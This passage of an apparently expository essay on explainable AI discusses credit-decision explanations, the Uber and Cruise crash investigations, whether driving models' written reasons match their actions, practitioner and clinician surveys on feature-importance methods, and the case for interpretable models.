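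The second statement is easier to get right, because the lender can check it by running the model again with a lower card balance. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different personal data comes close to this kind of statement, which Regulation B doesn't require. To be useful, the statement has to describe a change the applicant can make. Learning that she would have passed if she were ten years older doesn't help her. The statement also holds only for the model used to refuse her. If the lender retrains the model or raises the pass mark while she pays off her cards, she could follow correct advice and still be refused.

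## Automated driving: crash investigations and explanations of driving models

Unlike a refused borrower, who has weeks to study her letter, a driver cannot study an explanation in the last second before a crash. Most drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. These figures come from the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of a San Francisco crash, which the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in two seconds.

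The people who can use explanations of driving software are therefore mostly engineers, investigators and regulators. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) matches explanations to the people who need them. A regulator wants to know before approval how a model behaves in general, while an investigator also wants to know after a crash why it produced a particular output. For investigators, McDermid and colleagues suggest SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the input would have changed the output. They doubt that drivers would find explanations useful while driving.

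### Explanations during the drive

Some automated cars have a safety driver or remote operator, who might have time to read a little. In 2018, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, a second after the software had detected an emergency. An earlier alarm could have helped her, but a list of reasons would only have distracted her from the road.

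A remote operator may have slightly longer. In the San Francisco crash of 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, drove on with her underneath it, and stopped again about seven seconds after the first stop. An operator with live video, the message "side collision, pulling over" and a way to stop the car might have noticed the mistake and intervened in that time. This kind of message gives the software's conclusion, which is simpler than explaining which inputs led to it. Fortune (2024) reports that an internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

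### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber car, a Volvo converted for automated driving, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and a playback of its sensor data that Uber provided.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
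|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
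| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine where she was heading and usually treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in the car's path.

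The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. Uber had also not designed it to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's engineers chose all of these rules, and the NTSB could trace their effects in the logs. The timeline doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. An accurate importance score for each part of the sensor data might have explained that. But Uber could remove much of the danger without knowing the reason. It changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, so that a wrong label does less harm.

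Investigators also wanted to know what could have prevented the crash, which the companies studied using simulations. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system on, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But simulations can at least be used to examine whether a different design would have avoided the crash, which a ranking of inputs can't.

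The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. People who saw only the video could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was too dark to detect her in time. An engineer who believed this might have installed better sensors without fixing the tracking fault in every car.

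Many of the NTSB's findings concern people and procedures. The safety driver was streaming a television show and looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the remaining one. The NTSB recommended better safety management and outside review of test plans, but did not call for explanations of a model's outputs. This fits McDermid and colleagues' view that importance scores can describe a model but not justify it, because the people who developed it have to answer for their decisions.

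### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. According to the Exponent analysis that Cruise filed, the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later. It then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have done this.

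Exponent found several causes for the second movement. The software had the wrong position for the pedestrian and misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map made the software classify the place as unsuitable for stopping. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software detected this mismatch and stopped the car.

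Exponent's engineers replayed the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They also studied videos, sensor records and design documents, and interviewed Cruise employees. They don't mention feature importance when describing these methods. However, large parts of the published analysis are blacked out, so they may have used it in work the public can't see.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software classified her correctly only some of the time. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the car's second movement, because the software responds the same way after hitting a pedestrian as after hitting any other object that isn't a vehicle. Even a perfectly accurate heat map of the classifier could therefore have misled the engineers, because it would have explained an output that didn't affect whether the car drove on.

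Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the software. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise changed the collision software and says the new version would have kept the car where it was.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leadership knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In the first meetings with federal and state regulators, its staff played or tried to play a 45-second video and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging. Poor internet connections made the video hard or impossible to follow in some meetings. Cruise also gave journalists inaccurate background information and a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

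Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports left out the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asserted that Cruise already knew about it when it filed them. Chapman (2024) reports in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on Cruise's behalf, blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors. In a later criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

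Cruise was right that the Nissan had caused the first collision, but a regulator who heard only that had no reason to examine how Cruise's software behaves after a crash. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise estimated that a similar collision was unlikely in the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, so the omission probably added little danger on the road. The misleading explanation still delayed action on a safety fault, though it came from people rather than a method such as SHAP.

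### Importance scores for driving models

The logs were informative in both investigations because the software worked in stages, and each stage left a record that people could read, such as "bicycle" or "side collision". Some driving models instead use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Their logs may contain only those images and commands, which gives investigators more reason to want importance scores.

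Kim and Canny studied such a network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), using 16 hours of driving data. The network's attention weights mark parts of the image that may have influenced the steering. To find out which parts did, the researchers hid each marked region in turn and ran the network again. If the steering angle hardly changed, they removed that region from the attention map. The resulting maps were simpler and included features that human drivers also use. This is a deletion test without retraining, so it isn't fully reliable, but it does check each region against the network's behaviour.

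Models that learn by imitating human drivers can pick up shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the camera images, a model may learn to brake when it is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. The model predicts the human driver's recorded actions very well, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model may never brake. An accurate heat map would highlight the light, and an engineer would probably understand the problem immediately.

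Other shortcuts are harder to see. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving a driving model information about the car's recent past improved its results on recorded data but made it drive worse. Their own experiments used video games and simulated control tasks, not cars. Their method looks for the true causes by testing models that rely on different sets of inputs, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Like Kim and Canny's filter, it depends on interventions.

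*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer importance measure as reliable and fast, and includes synthetic vehicle data among its tests. For a model with one output, the basic formula uses only the average and spread of the feature and of the output, so it doesn't account for which feature value occurred with which output. Shuffling a car's speed readings among the recorded moments would leave the score for speed unchanged, even though it would destroy any link to the output. If a model returned the car's speed as its output, the two averages would be equal and the formula would give speed a score of zero. An engineer should not use this basic score to decide what a driving model relies on.

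### Driving models that write their reasons

Some recent driving models generate a plain-language explanation before they plan a path. An explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist on the right" is easier to understand than a heat map, but the cyclist may not be why the model slowed the car.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning determines the path it plans. The researchers trained models to write their reasoning before planning a path, and compared the effects of removing different kinds of information. The models planned much worse without data on the car's own motion and its route, but only slightly worse without the written reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the path. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that models that process images and text often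 gave plausible answers about a traffic scene when the images were degraded or missing, much as some medical models can answer questions about an X-ray without seeing it.

Developers can train a driving model so that its stated reasons match its actions. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 (2025) this way, by rewarding consistency between the two. This should reduce obvious contradictions, such as a model that outputs "stopping" while the car accelerates. But consistency doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the action. If the model gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing down, it may have slowed because the car in front did. To find out, engineers can remove the cyclist from a simulated scene and see whether the car still slows down.

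### What the rules require

Current rules on automated vehicles mainly require records and evidence of safety. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes by set deadlines and to describe what happened before, during and after each crash. A company can meet this requirement without explaining why its model misclassified an object. Cruise violated the order by leaving out a basic fact that its staff already knew.

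The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark. It holds a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones rather than assign blame. These inspectors will need accurate explanations of what went wrong, but the Act does not specify whether these should come from logs, simulations or importance scores.

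UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on certain roads, requires a data recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. For each takeover prompt, the recorder also stores a reason from a fixed list, such as a system failure. Investigators can understand these entries easily, but the entries don't show which pixels or sensor readings led to the prompt.

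Feature importance could still become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important in safety approval because tests of machine learning are unlikely to become as rigorous as tests of conventional software. The forecast is reasonable, but the two crashes give it little support because the most useful explanations of them came from readable logs.

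### How much of the case for driving rests on analogy

There appears to be no public case of investigators tracing a crash to a wrong feature-importance explanation. There is direct evidence that driving models can learn shortcuts and produce explanations that don't match how they make decisions, and that wrong or incomplete accounts of a crash can hide a fault. The claim that a wrong importance score would injure people on the road is supported mainly by reasoning and by analogy with medicine and credit.

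McDermid and colleagues recommend importance methods for accident investigation, but they demonstrate one of them on a hospital model. They trained two networks to predict when patients are ready to come off a ventilator. Both were right about 87% of the time, but according to the importance scores, one relied much more on age and gender. A regulator could ask useful questions about that difference, and a similar comparison might help to choose between driving models. But the hospital example doesn't show whether the scores would be accurate for a network that processes camera and laser data.

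The analogy is also imperfect because engineers can often test an explanation before they act on it. In the earlier calculation, a right explanation had a benefit of 10 and a wrong one did harm of 50. If 80% are right and engineers act on all of them, the net value is 8 − 10 = −2. If they rerun the model first and discard nine in ten of the wrong ones, it becomes 8 − 1 = +7. A doctor at the bedside or a refused borrower can rarely do this. But an engineer's mistake can affect every car that runs the software, and rerunning the model helps only if someone simulates the right situation. Cruise's fault, for example, could appear when a car hit a person who was already low on the ground in front of it.

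## Surveys and interviews: who uses explanations and what they find meaningful

Engineers are the main readers of explanations in many organisations, not only in companies that build automated cars. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanations, and the others described their organisations' experience with them. Feature importance was by far the most common type of explanation, and most organisations that used it relied on Shapley values. Machine learning engineers usually read the explanations to check models before release. Experts such as loan officers were the next most common readers, and the people affected by a model's decisions seldom saw an explanation.

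The interviewees had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often clashed with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a pattern with no causal basis. Some took too long to compute while a user waited, and others risked revealing private data.

In examples from lending, insurance and content moderation, organisations judged explanations by completeness, meaning whether the scores add up to the right total. Individual scores can be wrong even when the total is right. Many organisations also wanted explanations to match experts' intuition. A mismatch is useful if it makes an engineer suspect the model, as the asthma rule did. If she instead switches to an explanation method that looks more sensible, she may hide the model's fault.

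These interviews are several years old, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. More professionals now work with machine learning models. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey from late 2024 in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice. The figure doesn't measure how many of them see explanations.

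### When methods give different reasons

Data scientists who use more than one explanation method often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

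Nearly all the interviewees said that the sizes of scores from different methods can't be compared. They looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The invented lists below show how two methods might explain one applicant's credit score. A minus means that the feature lowered the score.

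| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card utilisation (−) | Card utilisation (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Missed payments (−) | Length of credit history (+) |
| 4 | Length of credit history (+) | Recent applications (−) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Utilisation and income also have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Utilisation and length of history have the same sign, so sign agreement is 0.5. Only utilisation matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The last two measures compare the order of features that the user selects, either as a correlation or as the share of pairs in the same order. For the three shared features, both would be 1, even though income counts against the applicant in one list and in her favour in the other.

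Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods, using data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Agreement on the top five features looked better, but with only seven features in total, any two lists of five must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

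The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were each described by twenty features, and more still about news articles. Among the top 11 words in an article, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a feature agreement of 0.95, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

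Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Two measures of sensitivity, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, agreed closely. So did two measures of contribution, Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But the two kinds of measure disagreed with each other. The study compared the methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how often any of them was wrong.

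In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. They justified their choices by a method's theory or how recent it was (about a third of the reasons given), by how well the explanation matched their intuition (another third), and by the suitability of LIME and SHAP for data in tables (23%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the easiest one to implement, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring accuracy. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

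*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar explanations of them. Engineers would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, although two methods can produce the same wrong one.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians may worry less about conflicting explanations than data scientists do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed doctors and nurses about explanations of predictive alerts and concluded that differences between explanations aren't a problem in themselves, as long as each is consistent with the clinician's reasoning. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a reasonable way to choose an easy-to-use explanation, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is accurate.

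The same interviews show that needs vary. A nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. Another thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, because they are still learning. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which explanations became more important when the model's answer might differ from the clinician's.

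Developers don't always supply what clinicians want. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their normal work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Even an accurate list of SHAP scores might not help a clinician decide what to do next.

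The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors. Legal risk may affect what they want from an explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors order extra tests partly to protect themselves against malpractice claims, and that researchers have rarely studied how such concerns affect the information doctors need from AI.

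In a small study, *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust or distrust a system, but they still consistently asked for explanations. This ranking makes sense because a clinical trial can show whether a model's outputs are right, which an explanation usually can't do.

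### What patients prefer

Patients and doctors may prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, such as tracing breathlessness to fluid in the lungs, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

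This may be because a counterfactual requires less medical knowledge than a mechanism. But doctors can find comparisons useful too. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the designers of the CheXplain tool included contrasting X-rays because physicians said they often compare normal and abnormal images to reach a decision.

### Do readers understand the features?

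An explanation in plain language can still fail if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They use their Feature Understandability Scale, in which people rate each feature from one to five on eight or nine statements about what it means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. The feature's score is the average of these ratings.

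Rossberg and colleagues applied the scale to two datasets, one used to predict which telephone customers will leave and the other to predict whether someone smokes from physical measurements. They selected the ten most predictive features, kept the five that people understood best and trained a model on those. They compared it with a model trained on the five most predictive features and report that accuracy stayed high.

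Because this approach changes the model itself, an explanation can use familiar features and still be accurate. The evidence is preliminary, because the raters weren't the intended readers and nobody has yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone. The scale also measures how well people think they understand a feature, so an applicant might give "income" the top rating without knowing whether the lender counts her income before or after tax.

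### Different uses call for different explanations

Readers' needs also depend on what they are doing. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate twelve qualities of an explanation for different uses, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table shows the average ratings for three of these qualities, which roughly correspond to accurate, meaningful and plausible explanations.

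| Use | Truthful about the AI | Easy to understand | Fits what the reader knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.18 |
| Judging what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.69 |
| Making a decision | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.43 |
| Adjusting a system's behaviour | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.55 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 3.36 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 3.27 |

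Participants wanted auditors to have the most accurate explanations, even if these were harder to read. For someone getting to know a system, they rated ease of understanding slightly higher than accuracy. They also gave high ratings to showing how certain the model is and stating the explanation's limitations, which few explanation methods do.

The experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between medical diagnosis, loans and three other applications. But each expert rated only one application, with about seven experts per application, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

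An experiment on automated driving supports the idea that an explanation can suit one task better than another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites this experiment, in which Omeiza and colleagues studied contrastive explanations, which give the reason a car did one thing rather than another. People who received them understood the car no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

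### One model, three readers

In an invented example, a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of being readmitted within a month at 24%, compared with an average of 14%. Her kidney test adds 5 percentage points, her earlier admissions add 4, her ward code adds 3, and her stable weight subtracts 2.

An engineer needs all four scores and should worry most about the ward code, because it could be a shortcut. She would compare its effect across many patients and test the model without it. A doctor may want to know that the kidney test matters most, how reliable the estimate is for patients like this one, and whether to arrange an early check-up. For a patient, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends a plain account of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes her options. The patient might also ask what her risk would be with a normal kidney test.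 The hospital would have to run the model again, and the new figure would describe the model's output, not the effect of treating her kidneys.

All three explanations can be accurate, even though two of them leave things out. But if the hospital drops the ward code from the doctor's version because it isn't medical, she sees a sensible clinical explanation and can't tell that 3 of the 10 extra points come from something that may have nothing to do with the patient's health. A hospital that shortens an explanation should therefore keep any feature that might make the reader doubt the prediction.

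### Preferred explanations and better ones

People's preferences are reasonable evidence of what they find clear or convenient, but not of whether an explanation is accurate. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh compared explanations of a model that estimates risks to mothers' health, and preferred a combination of methods in 30 of 42 responses. Each clinician answered three times, so this is weaker evidence than 42 independent opinions, and all had less than five years' experience. More importantly, they couldn't tell from reading the combined explanation whether it described the model correctly.

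Preferences don't show whether an explanation improves decisions. In experiments, persuasive text increased people's reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* uses the term "white box paradox" to describe how convincing explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice. As a practical consequence, Columbia DBMI describes a patient who arrives convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, leaving the doctor to find the right one and also change the patient's mind.

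Even the same person's answers may conflict. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients trusted a doctor working alone the most but preferred decisions that a doctor made with the help of a risk score. There is a similar tension between the surveys of practitioners. Liao and colleagues' participants rated agreement with prior knowledge among the least important qualities of an explanation, yet about a third of the reasons that Krishna and colleagues' participants gave for their choices concerned intuition. The groups were different, but people may also value plausibility more than they admit.

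Researchers could test this by repeating Krishna and colleagues' second study with a model for which each feature's true contribution is known, such as one that adds up separate terms. They could then count how often practitioners choose the accurate explanation when a false one looks more natural.

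## Three responses: more accurate explanations, interpretable models or testing without explanations

Practitioners often choose explanation methods by habit or intuition, and popular ones can give wrong reasons for a model's output. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want to make explanations more accurate and report how accurate they are. Rudin and others would replace black boxes (models too complex or secret for anyone to understand) with interpretable models. A third group, mainly in medicine, would stop requiring explanations and judge models by how well they work in trials.

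### Making explanations more accurate

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that every technology fails in some ways and remains useful as long as people know how to deal with the failures. Many researchers misuse p-values, for example, but Cinà and colleagues don't consider that a reason to abandon significance tests. They also think AI needs more oversight than other treatments, because a model can be biased against some groups of patients, rely on spurious correlations or become unreliable when its input data change.

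A lender can check how accurate its explanations are by testing a sample of its letters before relying on them. Suppose each letter names the factor that lowered the applicant's score the most. The lender sets one factor at a time to its reference value, runs the model again and checks whether the named factor makes the largest difference. If 45 of 50 letters pass, the estimated accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 98%, which includes the 83.3% at which explanations broke even in the earlier cost-benefit example. If 180 of 200 pass, the interval runs from 86% to 94%, and the lender can be fairly confident that their accuracy is above 83.3%.

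The lender can also report uncertainty in the scores. SHAP software usually samples only some of the possible orders of features, so its scores vary from run to run. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing only the random seed changes which features appear important. Suppose that, after 100 sampled orders, income has a score of −12 and card utilisation −10, each with a standard error of 0.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the lender shouldn't call income the main reason in its letter. With 1,600 orders, the standard errors fall to 0.2 and the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6. The narrower interval shows that the software has sampled enough orders, but it doesn't show that a Shapley value answers the applicant's question.

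Other options are to give correlated features a joint score or to answer a narrower question, such as whether a lower card balance would have been enough to change the decision.

A common objection is that nobody agrees on what a good explanation is, so nobody can measure whether explanations are improving. Martens and colleagues call the problem ill-defined, because a good explanation has to fit what its recipient already understands, and this depends on the person, the purpose and the situation. Cinà and colleagues accept that the lack of an objective measure is a barrier, but hope that work with social scientists, including studies of what users prefer, will lead to better benchmarks. This reply is weak on accuracy, because people can prefer a wrong explanation.

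A better reply is that the lender can decide exactly what its letter claims and test that claim, without a general standard for judging explanations. The statement "you would have scored 605 with your cards paid off" is true or false even if people disagree about what makes an explanation good.

However, a lender can mislead people even with explanations that would pass any test of accuracy, by choosing which true statements to make. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned more than $3,000, held her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less, but deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

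The applicant would be better protected if someone other than the bank could choose which inputs to test. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that users of medical AI could similarly ask for a model's output with changed inputs. They mention a decision aid that doctors and parents can use together to see how uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby. An auditor with similar access to the bank's model could change the applicant's gender and see the result. Banks may resist, because the results can reveal their thresholds.

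### Replacing black boxes with models people can read

Rudin doubts that better explanations can solve the problem. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the same model, and people could use the explanation instead of the black box. Any other explanation differs from the model somewhere, and the reader doesn't know where.

This is convincing for explanations that imitate a whole model, such as a small decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc explanation. The statement "Your score would have been 20 points higher if you had used 30% of your limit" can be entirely true of a model without being a copy of it. It is incomplete, and readers go wrong when they infer more than it says, for example that it also holds for their neighbour.

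Rudin also argues that giving up the black box often costs nothing. Her best-known example is the court risk score COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A program called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

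and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in less than a minute.

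A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three items. A judge can also see that the three rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison shows that three rules can match a widely used product, but not that they can match the best possible model. Larger comparisons are more informative. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) includes the explainable boosting machine, a readable model much like the 2015 pneumonia model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with logistic regression and decision trees on seven datasets. The table shows the best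 result for each kind of model, and for *XNNTab* it shows the datasets with the smallest and largest gaps between the two kinds.

| Data | Measure | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 real datasets | AUC | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| 16 artificial datasets | AUC | 0.935 | 0.930 |
| Smallest gap in *XNNTab* | Macro F1 | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| Largest gap in *XNNTab* | Macro F1 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

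AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. On the real datasets, the black box ranked only about 14 more pairs in 10,000 correctly. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each class, where 1 is perfect. On four of the seven datasets, the better of the two simple models came within 0.04 of the best black box, but on the worst it fell far behind. The new network that *XNNTab* proposes scored 0.634 on that dataset, nearly matching the best black box. The paper counts it as fully interpretable, though a doctor might find it harder to read than a scoring table.

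Interpretable models also differ in size. The compact models in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* had 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the strongest models, but their average AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 lower. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a larger model that a specialist can study for an afternoon and a smaller one that a nurse can use at the bedside.

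A developer also can't pick the best interpretable method from a list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at classification, which includes predicting default or death, and measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help to choose one.

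In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. According to Rudin, who was on one of the teams, interpretable models predicted just as well as black boxes, and her team's additive model won a prize.

Rudin explains such results with what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. When this set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one readable model. The variety that makes importance rankings change after retraining may therefore also make a black box unnecessary. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

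The argument is much weaker for images, driving and language. Rudin limits her main claim to tables whose columns have a clear meaning, but a pixel or a fragment of a word has little meaning by itself. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of other clay-coloured sparrows. The network uses these comparisons in its calculation and is about as accurate as the black box it came from. However, a viewer who sees two similar heads can't tell whether the network is comparing the beak, the colour or the background.

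No fully readable model appears to drive from camera images or write text as well as large neural networks do. Developers can still make the intermediate steps of driving software readable, as they were in the logs that helped investigators after the Uber and Cruise crashes.

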